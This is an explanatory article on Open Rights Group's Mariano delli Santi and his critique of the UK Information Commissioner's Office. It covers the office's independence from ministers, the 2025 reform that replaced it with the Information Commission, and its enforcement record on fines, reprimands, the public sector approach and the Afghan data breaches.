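# Mariano delli Santi on the independence and enforcement record of the UK Information Commissioner's Office

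## The regulator, its critic and the 2025 reform

Mariano delli Santi, Legal and Policy Officer at the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (ORG), argues that the UK's data protection regulator is too close to ministers and too timid in enforcing the law. The regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026. A board-led body, the Information Commission, has since taken over its functions under a reform that ORG believes leaves both faults in place. In *Wanted* (2026), delli Santi wrote that the ICO's closeness to government had allowed bad data practices to spread through public bodies.

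The regulator and the government reject this. Responding to an earlier ORG report, an ICO spokesperson said in *Statement in response to the Open Rights Group’s report* (2023) that everything the office did, from advice to fines, aimed to protect people's rights and support organisations. Ministers promise "strong, independent oversight" from the new body. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) adds that the handover changes neither the regulator's role nor its powers. The department presents this continuity as reassuring, but it is close to what delli Santi objects to.

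Delli Santi's background is in data protection compliance. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Mariano delli Santi*, a short profile from a German political foundation, he took a law degree at the University of Milan and a master's in IT law at the University of Tartu, then worked as legal counsel in data protection. His staff page, Open Rights Group's *Mariano delli Santi*, adds that he served as Data Protection Officer (the person who monitors an organisation's compliance from within) for the political party Volt Europa, and sat on a panel that advised the UK government on privacy in its One Login identity scheme. Open Rights Group (ORG), founded in 2005, is a non-profit company that campaigns and litigates on digital rights. It openly campaigns for an overhaul of the ICO through its *Reset the ICO*, and its dispute with the regulator over online advertising dates back to a 2018 complaint.

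### What the regulator can do

The ICO enforced the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It also enforced the laws that entitle the public to information held by public bodies, and the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which cover things such as cookies and marketing calls.

When an organisation mishandles personal data, the regulator's mildest response is advice, given as guidance or as recommendations after an audit. A reprimand is stronger. It is a published written finding that the organisation broke the law, but it carries no penalty and does not require the organisation to do anything. An enforcement notice is a binding order to take or stop specified steps. A fine is more severe still, and for the gravest breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before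 imposing a fine, the regulator must send a notice of intent. It must then issue the final penalty, or confirm in writing that there will be none, within six months or as soon as reasonably practicable after that.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the DUA Act) extended the regulator's powers. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) lists two new investigative powers. The regulator can now make an organisation commission and pay for a technical report on its own systems, for instance on how its encryption works, and it can compel a person to attend an interview. The Act also raised the maximum fine for breaches of the electronic communications rules to the UK GDPR level, as the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) confirmed. A lack of legal powers is therefore a weak explanation for any reluctance to enforce. Delli Santi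 instead argues that the regulator seldom goes beyond advice and reprimands.

The same powers make the ICO one of the main regulators of artificial intelligence in the UK, which has no general AI statute. Data protection law applies to personal data processed by any technology, so it covers a developer who trains a model on text about identifiable people and an employer who runs job applications through a ranking tool. In a March 2024 briefing for Open Rights Group, delli Santi argued that the ICO's role in governing AI is pivotal because AI systems so often process personal data. The ICO's draft strategy for 2026 to 2028, summarised in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO issues draft corporate strategy for consultation*, makes AI one of four priorities, alongside children's data, public sector data use and cyber resilience. But an AI system that handles no personal data falls outside the ICO's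 remit, however much harm it might do.

The ICO audited automated hiring tools and made almost 300 recommendations to improve compliance. Delli Santi objects that the ICO found infringements of workers' rights but took no enforcement action over them.

He also criticises the office for no longer speaking out about automated decisions. UK law used to give people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine. When Boris Johnson's government proposed to remove it, the ICO objected and suggested extending the protection to partly automated decisions. Delli Santi says the office dropped that position once John Edwards became Commissioner, and that the DUA Act then removed the right in most circumstances. In its response to the earlier Conservative bill, the ICO (2023) said it had raised concerns about losing the right to human review and was pleased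 that ministers had kept it. The two accounts can both be true because they concern different protections. Human review lets someone challenge a machine's decision after it is made, whereas the older right prevented many such decisions from being made at all.

### From one office-holder to a board

In law the ICO was a corporation sole, a legal person made up of one office-holder at a time. Every statutory power belonged to the Information Commissioner, and staff exercised those powers on the Commissioner's behalf. The management board's main purpose was to assist the Commissioner, according to the ICO's *Management board*, and the executive directors attended without a vote. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, who had worked there for 28 years, told an audience that giving one person so much power was "almost preposterous when you say it out loud", according to IAPP's *ICO CEO Paul Arnold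 on what's ahead for the agency's reforms*.

The DUA Act replaced this with a body corporate whose executive and non-executive members, including a chair and a chief executive, share responsibility for decisions. The chair keeps the title "Information Commissioner" but no longer holds the powers alone. The bill as first published provided for between 3 and 14 members, with non-executives outnumbering executives as far as possible, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Say hello to the Information Commission*. The government said it wanted to bring the regulator into line with other British regulators and make its decisions more diverse and resilient.

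The same Act changed the regulator's duties. Its principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations process it. The regulator must also weigh secondary considerations, including innovation, competition, the prevention of crime, national security and the particular vulnerability of children. Delli Santi wants the government to make effective monitoring and enforcement the regulator's main objective, ahead of other considerations. He also wants a clear duty to investigate complaints and a working route of appeal for people whose complaints fail.

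The move to a board does little to settle those demands. A board can be as cautious about fines as one person, and its independence depends a good deal on who appoints its members and who can set its priorities. Ministers have held or sought a large say in both.

### How the reform came about

The idea of a board is older than the present dispute, and the regulator itself favoured it.

- **2021.** The Conservative government consulted on *Data: a new direction*, a plan to loosen data protection law after Brexit. In its own history of the dispute, Open Rights Group treats this political shift as the start of the trouble, after a promising spell that included a record fine for British Airways. The Commissioner of the day, Elizabeth Denham, in *Response to DCMS consultation Data*, welcomed a statutory board with a separate chair and chief executive, and stressed the value of an independent regulator.
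- **4 January 2022.** John Edwards, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner for the previous eight years, succeeded Denham on a five-year term.
- **18 July 2022.** The government presented the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill). It later revised the text, and in May 2023 Edwards gave the new version his full support, saying that it maintained the regulator's independence. The bill would also have let the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for data protection policy, designate priorities that the regulator had to take into account. It lapsed in 2024 when the general election was called.
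- **October 2024.** The new Labour government introduced the DUA Bill, which kept the board and dropped the priorities power. Edwards called it "a positive package of reform" in the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*. ORG welcomed the omission too, but in Open Rights Group's *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025), which gives delli Santi as its contact, it complained that the bill left the ICO's independence and performance unaddressed.
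- **19 June 2025.** The bill became law. Ministers then set up the Commission as a shell, without functions, while they recruited its members.

The Conservative front bench shared campaigners' unease about independence. In a Lords debate in March 2026 on the regulations that prepared the handover, it charged that the Act had given up independence for administrative convenience (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). The party's own bill had proposed the priorities power, which weakens the complaint.

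### Edwards's resignation and the handover

Edwards, whose term as Commissioner ran until January 2027, was to become the Commission's first chair under the transitional plan, but he never took the post. On 26 February 2026 he stepped back from his duties while an independent investigator examined complaints about his behaviour at work, and he resigned on 19 June. The ICO (2026) said the investigation had concluded that there was a case to answer and that his behaviour "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official". Lisa Nandy, the minister who later took over responsibility for the regulator, put the outcome more strongly, telling Parliament that the investigation had upheld multiple allegations (Nandy 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*).

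Muncaster (2026) reports the public statements from both sides in *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*. Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State, wrote that she had seen evidence of vulgar and highly sexualised language in Edwards's dealings with staff, and that several women had told the investigator they felt offended, shocked and uncomfortable. Edwards accepted that he had shown poor judgement and made inappropriate attempts at humour that caused offence.

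For almost four months, the one person who held all the regulator's legal powers was away from work but still in office. Staff carried on under a scheme of delegation, and after the resignation Arnold temporarily held the Commissioner's responsibilities. The arrangement was plainly fragile, and the episode is a better practical argument for a board than any in the government's factsheet.

In July Andy Burnham's new government abolished Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was overseeing the reform, and moved sponsorship of the regulator to Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* recounts.

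The Information Commission took over on 30 September with Arnold as interim chief executive and seven non-executive members, including Scott McPherson, a former director general in four government departments (Markson, *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, 2026). It had a deputy chair but no chair. Recruitment for a chair had opened on 15 July, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's advertisement, *Information Commission Chair* (2026), gave 6 November as the expected end of interviews. The preferred candidate must then appear before a parliamentary select committee, after which the Crown makes the appointment. As of early December 2026, the government had not named anyone.

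On 26 November Nandy launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, led by Karon Monaghan KC, a barrister who specialises in employment and equality law. Monaghan will examine how staff raise concerns and what managers do about them, how leadership works in practice, and whether there are lessons to learn from the regulator's relationship with its sponsoring department. She will not reopen the investigation into Edwards or make findings about named individuals. Her report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and the government has promised to publish it.

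Kendall had first announced a review in July. The staff union PCS objected in *Discrimination, harassment and bullying at the ICO* that the plan lacked independence, scope and credibility. Monaghan's later appointment partly meets that objection, because she is to work independently of both the department and the Commission. The review has limited relevance to delli Santi's argument. It may produce evidence on how closely the regulator and its sponsoring department work together, but Nandy did not list enforcement of data protection law among its subjects.

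Delli Santi keeps the conduct case separate from his own criticism of the ICO. He called the affair appalling, but wrote that it "cannot become an excuse to overshadow the deeper issues", mainly timid enforcement, which he traces to the previous Commissioner's tenure and long before it. He is right to separate them, because the way Edwards spoke to his staff is not evidence of how the office chose between a reprimand and a fine. But Edwards is responsible for one policy at the centre of the dispute, the "public sector approach" of 2022, under which the ICO preferred reprimands and engagement to fines when public bodies broke the law.

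Delli Santi argues that the collapse of the ICO's leadership shows a need to restore integrity at the top, and he links this to the "revolving doors" through which, he says, senior staff often leave for the industries they were meant to police. He proposes a waiting period before they may take such jobs, based on a Californian model. The workplace findings do not support that proposal, which would need evidence about where senior staff went after leaving and how they had treated their future employers while in office.

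## Whether ministers have too much influence over the regulator

On independence, Delli Santi objects to the powers the law gives ministers, the way they filled the Commissioner's post in 2021, and the ICO's willingness to go along with government when no law required it to. His argument is strongest on appointments, where the DUA Act gave ministers a new power. The evidence that the ICO gave in to political pressure is weaker.

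### Powers in law

The Conservatives' DPDI Bill would have given ministers the most influence over the regulator. In *The ICO isn't working and how Parliament can fix it* (2024), a briefing for the House of Lords, delli Santi objected to the strategic priorities power in clause 32, to a new ministerial role in codes of practice, and to the minister's right to appoint the non-executive members of the planned Information Commission. Labour left the strategic priorities power out of its own bill, and the DUA Act does not contain it. In *The Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), delli Santi, writing for ORG, called the omission part of some "limited but welcome" progress.

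Edwards had been content with the power because other regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom, already work under a similar duty. But Ofcom mostly polices companies, while the ICO also investigated government departments, including the one that sponsored it. Ministers would therefore have set priorities for a body that could fine them. However, the duty was weak, because the regulator had to take the priorities into account but could then depart from them.

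| | Law before the DUA Act | DPDI Bill | DUA Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic priorities | No power | Secretary of State could designate them | No power |
| Codes of practice | Regulator consults the Secretary of State | Consultation, then recommendations from the Secretary of State before a code goes to Parliament | Consultation only |
| Appointing the head | Crown appoints the Commissioner on ministers' advice | Crown appoints the chair on ministers' advice | As in the DPDI Bill |
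| Removing the head | Crown, after a vote of both Houses of Parliament | Same | Same |
| Appointing other non-executives | No such members in law | Secretary of State | Secretary of State |
| Removing other non-executives | No such members in law | Secretary of State, on listed grounds | Secretary of State, on listed grounds |

A code of practice is formal guidance that courts must take into account where relevant. In *DUA Bill* (2025), his evidence to the House of Commons, delli Santi objected that the new Commission would have to consult the Secretary of State before putting a code to Parliament. The ICO already had to do this for the codes named in the 2018 Act, on subjects such as data sharing and direct marketing, so the DUA Act mostly extends an old arrangement. In his second-reading briefing of the same month, he also criticised a power for the minister to recommend adopting or rejecting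 a code, but that power came from a separate clause in the DPDI Bill that the DUA Bill did not include.

The power to appoint non-executives, by contrast, is new. The Secretary of State now chooses most of the people who share the regulator's powers. Lord Leong took the 2026 handover regulations through the Lords for the government. In the March debate, which Westminster Brief published, he said that spreading responsibility across a board would "ensure greater independence and integrity". A board does make the regulator less dependent on one person's judgement, but it does little to protect the regulator from the minister who picks most of its members.

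Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning* noted that the first seven non-executives had varied experience, but none in data protection law. The non-executives are serving three-year terms, and the chair will serve for four years. A Commissioner could serve a single term of up to seven years, although Edwards's was five. Shorter terms give ministers more frequent chances to change who runs the regulator.

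Delli Santi also warned that the bill left members open to removal for political reasons. His example was the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, whom the Labour government forced out in January 2025 to show that it was "serious about changing the culture of regulation". The warning is overstated for the Commission's chair, whose removal requires a vote of both Houses. The other non-executives are less secure because the Secretary of State can dismiss them without such a vote, though only on grounds such as serious misconduct or unfitness. Rules on dismissal also do not stop ministers from pressing a member to resign, as happened with the competition authority's chair.

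Ministers can also change the law that the regulator enforces. The DUA Bill let the Secretary of State use statutory instruments to add to a list of "recognised legitimate interests". These are purposes for which an organisation may use personal data without first weighing its own interests against those of the people concerned. Delli Santi, citing the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, notes that the Commons has not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. The previous government had defended such powers as a way to respond if ministers disagreed with how courts interpreted the law. Delli Santi replied that this takes away Parliament's main job. A minister who dislikes how the regulator applies a rule can sometimes change the rule, although the powers do not directly affect the regulator's independence.

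### Edwards's appointment and his support for the reforms

In 2021 Oliver Dowden, the minister for digital, presented choosing a new Commissioner as a first step towards reshaping data protection. Delli Santi writes in *The ICO isn't doing its job* (2026) that the government advertised for someone who would "support the government deregulatory agenda". A cross-party group of 30 MPs and peers asked ministers to halt the recruitment and restart it without criteria about policy outside the regulator's remit. They accused the government of wanting "an Information Commissioner whose policy views match its own".

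The government still named Edwards as its preferred candidate in August. A select committee was due to question him on 9 September, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Government announces preferred candidate for Information Commissioner* (2021). Ministers had always had the main say in choosing the Commissioner, but the protest was about their asking for a policy outlook as well as competence.

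Labour did something similar in July 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised for the Commission's first chair. The department wanted someone who would ensure that the body acts "independently and in the public interest", but it also expected the chair to "consider the government's wider strategic priorities", including economic growth and regulation that minimises burdens while protecting individual rights. Ministers pick the panel that assesses candidates, see the shortlist before interviews, and can decline to appoint anyone and rerun the competition. A year after Parliament passed an Act without the strategic priorities power, ministers put a softer version of it into the job description. Applicants can see from this what ministers want, although an advertisement creates no legal duty and a chair in post could disregard the line about priorities. The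 advertisement supports delli Santi's concern more directly than anything Edwards did after his appointment.

Delli Santi sees the effect of the 2021 criteria in Edwards's record. The ICO, he writes, quickly became the only regulator to back the DPDI Bill fully. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the National Data Guardian (who advises on the use of health data), the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission and two biometrics commissioners all raised concerns. One of them, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, has since signed ORG's petition, as his office announced in *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*. The ICO also dropped its earlier opposition to weaker rules on automated decisions. When Labour introduced its own bill, Edwards supported that too, although it left out several provisions he had favoured.

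All this fits a Commissioner who agreed with whoever was in power, but it also fits one who sincerely wanted a board and lighter rules and thought both bills good enough. Denham had welcomed a statutory board before him. The other watchdogs had different remits, and one of them, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had a stake in the outcome because the DPDI Bill would have abolished the office. Delli Santi concedes the gap in the argument, writing in 2024 and again in 2025 that "correlation does not prove causation".

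ORG's earlier study of data protection during the pandemic, when Denham was Commissioner, found the ICO more interested in being the government's "critical friend" than its regulator. If that is right, the closeness began before the 2021 recruitment, and a better-chosen Commissioner might not have ended it.

Delli Santi writes that Denham left in 2021 "only 5 years into her 7 year term". A transitional rule in the *Data Protection Act 2018* did give the Commissioner then in office seven years in total, including time already served. Denham had started in July 2016, so she could have stayed until mid-2023. But delli Santi offers no evidence that ministers pushed her out, and his 2024 briefing describes her as leaving when her "mandate" ended.

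His most specific evidence about Edwards is correspondence released under freedom of information law after the DPDI Bill lapsed. In February 2025 he told MPs that Edwards regretted Parliament's decision and directed staff to use the office's discretion to implement as much of the bill as possible, whatever Parliament wanted. In May 2026 he described the same correspondence differently, writing that Edwards was disappointed and said the ICO would review which proposals it could save "where legislative changes were not strictly required".

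Any regulator may review what existing law allows, but an order to carry out a rejected bill would be a serious abuse of office. The words delli Santi quotes in the later article support the first, milder account. Parliament had not rejected the bill either; it ran out of time at the 2024 election. The letters, as delli Santi quotes them, show that the Commissioner liked the reform enough to look for lawful ways to deliver parts of it, but not that ministers asked him to.

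Delli Santi had made a similar argument about the ICO's complaints page. In September 2022, two months after ministers presented the bill, the ICO began telling people to complain to the organisation concerned before coming to the regulator. The bill would have required this, and he suggested that the office might already be applying a law that Parliament had not passed. The timing gives his suggestion some support, but many complaints bodies ask people to try the organisation first, and the ICO could have made the change for its own convenience. Labour later left the requirement out of the DUA Bill.

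### The growth pledges and the 2026 memorandum

In January 2025 the ICO made a series of pledges in response to a government demand that regulators do more for economic growth. Delli Santi says that Edwards "capitulated". His argument does not depend on growth being a bad aim. In his evidence to MPs he cites the government's own guidance on regulators' duty to consider growth, which states that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance" and that lawbreaking harms businesses that follow the rules. A pledge to give firms clearer advice would be consistent with that guidance, unlike a pledge to go easier on them.

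Delli Santi comes closest to tying the growth agenda to a particular decision not to act when he discusses AI training. He told MPs that Meta suspended plans to train AI on its users' data in the EU after regulators intervened, and that the social media company X signed an undertaking there to stop similar use. The ICO was more tolerant and then, he says, presented this as an example of how it supports growth. But the ICO may have thought Meta's plans were lawful. The contrast with the EU is also weaker now because Meta went ahead with the training there in May 2025.

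The ICO and the government signed a memorandum of understanding on 8 January 2026. Delli Santi objects that it brings the regulator even closer to the departments it oversees. In May he quoted ministers describing a "relationship of partnership rather than opposition", but by July he was writing that the ICO itself had promised to be less oppositional. The ministers were describing how they would like the relationship to work, which is weaker evidence than a promise from the regulator. The memorandum also cannot override the ICO's statutory duty to act independently, and the ICO keeps its powers to investigate and fine departments.

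ICO officials who help government departments plan a project may find it hard to punish those departments when it goes wrong. Delli Santi gives an example from 2025, before the memorandum, when the tax authority, HMRC, used travel data to suspend child benefit for people it believed were living abroad. By his account, it wrongly targeted 15,000 families. A government review board had approved the pilot scheme at a meeting that ICO staff attended. Their attendance left the ICO badly placed to investigate the scheme afterwards, though it doesn't mean they approved it. He also complains that the ICO has advised ministers on how to weaken the Freedom of Information Act, a law it was there to enforce. Governments routinely ask regulators for technical advice on such changes, so the strength of this complaint depends on what the ICO recommended.

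### The warning about EU data flows

Delli Santi also gave MPs an economic reason to care about independence. Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has found that the UK protects data well enough, a finding called an adequacy decision. One of the Commission's criteria is an independent regulator. In his second-reading briefing, delli Santi warned that the DUA Bill would expose the decision to legal challenge. He cited an estimate that losing the decision would cost the UK between £1 billion and £1.6 billion.

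Some EU politicians shared the concern. The chair of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee wrote to the Commission in 2023 and again in March 2024 about the DPDI Bill's effect on the ICO's independence. Delli Santi reported that the Commission's reply to the first letter confirmed a real risk of revocation. He also told MPs that a European Parliament report on the EU's trade agreement with the UK had criticised the regulator's "very low rates of hard enforcement".

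So far his warning has not come true. The European Commission renewed the decision in December 2025, after the DUA Act had become law, and extended it until December 2031. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had asked the Commission to monitor several of the UK's changes, including ministers' new powers to amend data protection law by regulation. Much of the earlier criticism from Brussels concerned the DPDI Bill, and the strategic priorities power had gone by 2025. The legal challenge that delli Santi predicted is still possible, and the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down data arrangements with the United States that the Commission had approved. But the renewal is strong evidence against the claim that the new structure is plainly incompatible with EU standards.

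### Moving the regulator closer to Parliament

Delli Santi's main remedy is to take appointments and the budget away from ministers. In 2025 he asked MPs to revive amendments from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would have let the relevant select committee appoint the Commission's non-executives and control its budget. He points out that parliamentary committees made similar recommendations in 2003, 2006 and 2014, and that Gordon Brown's commission on the UK's future did so more recently. As a fallback, he suggested giving the committee a veto over appointments.

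The case against letting a select committee choose the members is that ministers answer to Parliament for their appointments, while a committee would later have to scrutinise its own choices. Government MPs also usually hold a majority on select committees, so the transfer would not take party politics out of the process. A committee veto avoids most of these difficulties, and the Treasury Committee already has one over appointments to lead the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. At present the committee that questions the preferred candidate for chair of the Information Commission can only report its view, which the government considers before confirming the appointment. A veto that also covered the other non-executives would limit the one large power that ministers gained under the DUA Act.

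His other proposal, the waiting period modelled on California's, is aimed at industry. For two years after leaving, members of the Commission could not work for the sectors they had regulated. In his 2024 briefing he cites two departures:

- **Elizabeth Denham** joined the law firm Baker McKenzie in December 2021, days after leaving office. The firm had advised Facebook on its appeal against the penalty that the ICO imposed over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.
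- **Simon McDougall**, a deputy commissioner, became chief compliance officer of ZoomInfo in January 2022, six months after his term ended. Delli Santi describes ZoomInfo as a data broker that takes part in real-time bidding, the automated auction of online advertising space. McDougall had been heavily involved in the ICO's investigations of both trades.

Neither case shows that a future job influenced a decision. Denham's suggests the opposite, since the ICO under her had penalised the firm's client. McDougall's is more concerning, because the ICO's investigation of real-time bidding had found widespread lawbreaking but led to no penalties. A waiting period would remove the suspicion without anyone having to prove a motive, but specialists may hesitate to join a regulator if they cannot return to their field. The 2024 amendment might also have missed people like McDougall, because it covered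 only members of the Commission, and a deputy who runs investigations need not be one. In July 2026 delli Santi called for the bar to cover "senior ICO figures", which would include such deputies.

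## Whether the regulator enforces the law

Delli Santi's other main complaint is that the ICO had strong powers and seldom used them. He wrote in evidence to MPs that the ICO relied on reprimands even for serious breaches, and that a reprimand gives an organisation no incentive to change because it has no further consequences. He also argued that the DUA Act would give the regulator new reasons for leniency. The ICO's record supports his complaint about enforcement against public bodies, and supported it for companies until 2025, when the ICO began to impose some of its largest fines.

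### Fines, notices and reprimands since 2021

The figures below are for UK GDPR cases, except in 2023-24, where ORG's count also includes spam and nuisance calls.

| Financial year | Fines on public bodies | Fines on companies and charities | Enforcement notices | Reprimands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 1 | 3 | 0 | No annual figure |
| 2023-24 (ORG's count) | 1 | 22 | 2 public, 20 private, 1 charity | 28 public, 7 private, 2 charity |
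| 2024-25 | 1 (£750,000) | 1 (£3.1 million) | 0 | 9 across all sectors |
| 2025-26 | 1 (£66,000) | 7 (£32.3 million) | 2 across all sectors | 7 across all sectors |

In his March 2024 briefing, delli Santi gave two totals for the four fines of 2021-22, £633,000 and £183,000. The lower total reflects a reduction in one of the fines. The ICO had fined the Cabinet Office £500,000 for publishing the addresses of people on the New Year Honours list, but in November 2022 it agreed to accept £50,000 instead.

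The 2023-24 count comes from *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi, 2024), ORG's own review of the regulator's year. Nearly all the private sector cases concerned unwanted marketing, and only eight fell under the UK GDPR. *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, by the Cambridge law professor David Erdos, lists three fines under that law, worth £13 million in total. Almost all of that was a £12.7 million penalty on TikTok for letting children under 13 use its platform.

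Erdos found that enforcement fell steeply the following year. The ICO opened 43 UK GDPR investigations, down from 285 the year before, and issued 9 reprimands, down from 31. The share of reported data breaches that led to an investigation halved to 3%. Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. Erdos rejects lack of money as an excuse, since the ICO had about 1,000 staff and was probably the best-resourced regulator of its kind in the world. The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence than the fall in the ICO's own figures, because Germany has a separate authority in each state and a count of fines favours regulators that issue many small ones.

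UK GDPR fines rose to £32.4 million in 2025-26, more than eight times the previous year's total. *Objective 1*, a chapter of the ICO's latest annual report, lists £14.47 million for Reddit, over its use of children's data, and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita, which took 58 hours to isolate an infected device while attackers stole nearly a terabyte of data. The ICO also fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million and the password manager LastPass £1.2 million for poor security. Some of the year's fines may not stand, since £18.3 million was still under appeal in July, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

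ORG wrote of a "collapse" in enforcement in November 2025, and delli Santi repeated the word in July 2026. The word is accurate for the number of investigations but no longer for fines on companies. But Reddit and Capita account for almost nine-tenths of the value of those fines, and an ordinary company still faced little risk of enforcement. Stephenson Harwood reports that the ICO formally investigated only 2% of breach reports in 2025-26 and closed 91% with informal advice.

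The ICO also issued fewer reprimands than fines that year, so Delli Santi's criticism that it relies on reprimands fits 2022 to 2024 better than the present. From his point of view the newer pattern is arguably worse, because the public at least learns from a reprimand who broke the law.

Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues suggest that the ICO was cautious because it had lost cases, including much of a long fight with the credit reference company Experian, and each defeat cost it money and damaged its reputation. Recent rulings have been more favourable. In July 2025 a tribunal found that the ICO had followed the correct procedure in fining TikTok, although TikTok has appealed, and in February 2026 the Court of Appeal backed its reading of the law in a case against the retailer DSG. If the ICO now expects to win, it may fine more readily, whoever is in government.

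### The public sector approach

Edwards began the public sector approach in June 2022 as a two-year trial. He promised more reprimands and enforcement notices, and fines only in "the most egregious cases". His main reason was that a fine on a hospital or council takes money from services that the victims of the breach may need, punishing them twice. When he confirmed the policy in the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), he added that the office could put pressure on public bodies in other ways, such as through senior officials or select committees. He also argued that early advice prevents expensive mistakes. One success he cited was in Scotland, where just under half of local authorities now achieve at least 90% compliance on people's requests for their own data.

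ORG points out that the ICO did not apply the same reasoning to charities. In April 2024 the ICO fined the Central YMCA, whose users also depend on its services.

The ICO's economists, who had no part in designing the trial, assessed it in the *Post-implementation review* (2024). They counted 60 reprimands to public bodies over the two years, up from 39 in the previous two. They estimated that without the policy the ICO would have imposed £23.2 million in fines, instead of £1.2 million. The Department for Education saved the most, avoiding a £10 million fine after a third party used a database of learners' records for commercial purposes. The Police Service of Northern Ireland, which had accidentally released details of its entire workforce, paid £750,000 instead of £5.6 million.

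The economists called the trial neither a straightforward success nor a failure. Nearly half of the data protection officers surveyed in central government reported new or improved processes. About a third of respondents thought the ICO's closer engagement had improved compliance, but as many saw no improvement. Several officers in local government and elsewhere in the public sector said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to get resources. One had kept quiet about the policy so that colleagues would still believe they could be fined. The samples are small (22 people answered the central government survey). Officials also have an interest in lighter penalties for their own employers, so the complaints from officers who wanted a stronger threat are more persuasive than the praise.

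The comparison with Europe gives delli Santi little support here, because more than a third of the countries in the European Economic Area never fine public bodies and about another third reduce the fines. Greece is one of the exceptions, and its regulator fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems at refugee centres.

The ICO used enforcement notices less than it had planned, which the economists attribute partly to the cases that happened to come in. But an enforcement notice takes no money from a hospital, so the argument about punishing victims is not a reason to avoid one.

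### Whether reprimands fail

Delli Santi's chief example of a repeat offender is the Home Office. In 2022 the ICO gave it three reprimands:

- one for a number of data protection breaches;
- one for recording and publishing, without consent, conversations with victims of the Windrush scandal, in which the department had wrongly treated long-settled residents, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants;
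- one for answering more than 22,000 requests for personal data late.

In 2024 the ICO issued the Home Office an enforcement notice and a formal warning over a pilot scheme that tracked up to 600 migrants with GPS tags. Delli Santi described this to MPs as "yet another reprimand" and took it as proof that the department ignored reprimands. ORG's alternative annual report, which he co-wrote, correctly lists it as an enforcement order. The ICO had therefore moved from reprimands to a binding measure, as he wants it to do. The three earlier reprimands did not keep the Home Office within the law, but the four cases involved different failings in a very large department.

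A less prominent example in the alternative annual report supports his argument better. Plymouth City Council, Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police had had backlogs of requests for personal data since 2018, and six years later the ICO sent each of them a "final reprimand". All three had kept breaking the same rule, and the ICO could have ordered them to clear their backlogs by a fixed date.

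*Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), an open letter from Open Rights Group and its allies to a parliamentary committee, also claims a "strong correlation" between the lack of formal action and a surge in breaches. After the public sector approach began, average breach reports from public bodies rose by 11% and complaints against them by 8%. The ICO's economists had warned against blaming or crediting the policy for such changes. Criminals can hack an organisation that has taken every reasonable precaution, and reports often arrive long after the failure that caused them. A rise in breach reports can even be a good sign, if more organisations are obeying their duty to report. Central government, where the ICO had concentrated its engagement, was also the only part of the public sector where reports did not rise in both years of the trial.

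Complaints to the ICO about all sectors then almost doubled, to 76,743 in 2025-26, and neither side has shown why. The regulator attributes the rise to greater public awareness of information rights and more confidence in using them. But its own survey gives that explanation little support, since the ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) puts awareness of data rights at 16%, the same as the year before. Weak enforcement does not explain the timing well either, because complaints surged in the year when fines rose most.

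### The Afghan data breaches

The Ministry of Defence twice exposed the data of Afghans who had sought relocation to Britain, and the ICO treated the two breaches very differently.

In 2021 Ministry of Defence officials sent emails that revealed the email addresses of 265 people eligible for relocation from Afghanistan. The ICO fined the ministry £350,000 in December 2023. It had started at £1 million, reduced that to £700,000 for mitigating factors such as the difficulty of the evacuation, and then halved it under its public sector approach. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said at the time that when a breach was bad enough to put lives at risk, the office had to "apply the full sanctions of the law".

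The second breach was much larger. In February 2022 the ministry leaked a spreadsheet with 33,000 lines of data on some 18,700 applicants. The leak put up to 100,000 people at risk, including relatives. A court order kept it secret until July 2025. The ICO did not open a formal investigation or issue a fine, enforcement notice or reprimand.

In July 2026 delli Santi wrote that at least 49 relatives or colleagues of affected Afghans had died in incidents linked to Taliban reprisals after the leak, and that 87% of those notified had received direct threats. The figures come from a survey that the charity Refugee Legal Support did with researchers at the universities of Lancaster and York, and submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in 2025. They are self-reported, and a survey cannot establish that the killers had the leaked spreadsheet. An earlier review for the ministry had judged it unlikely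 that the Taliban would target someone merely for being on the list. But the ICO did not need proof of deaths to act, because exposing the data was itself a serious breach.

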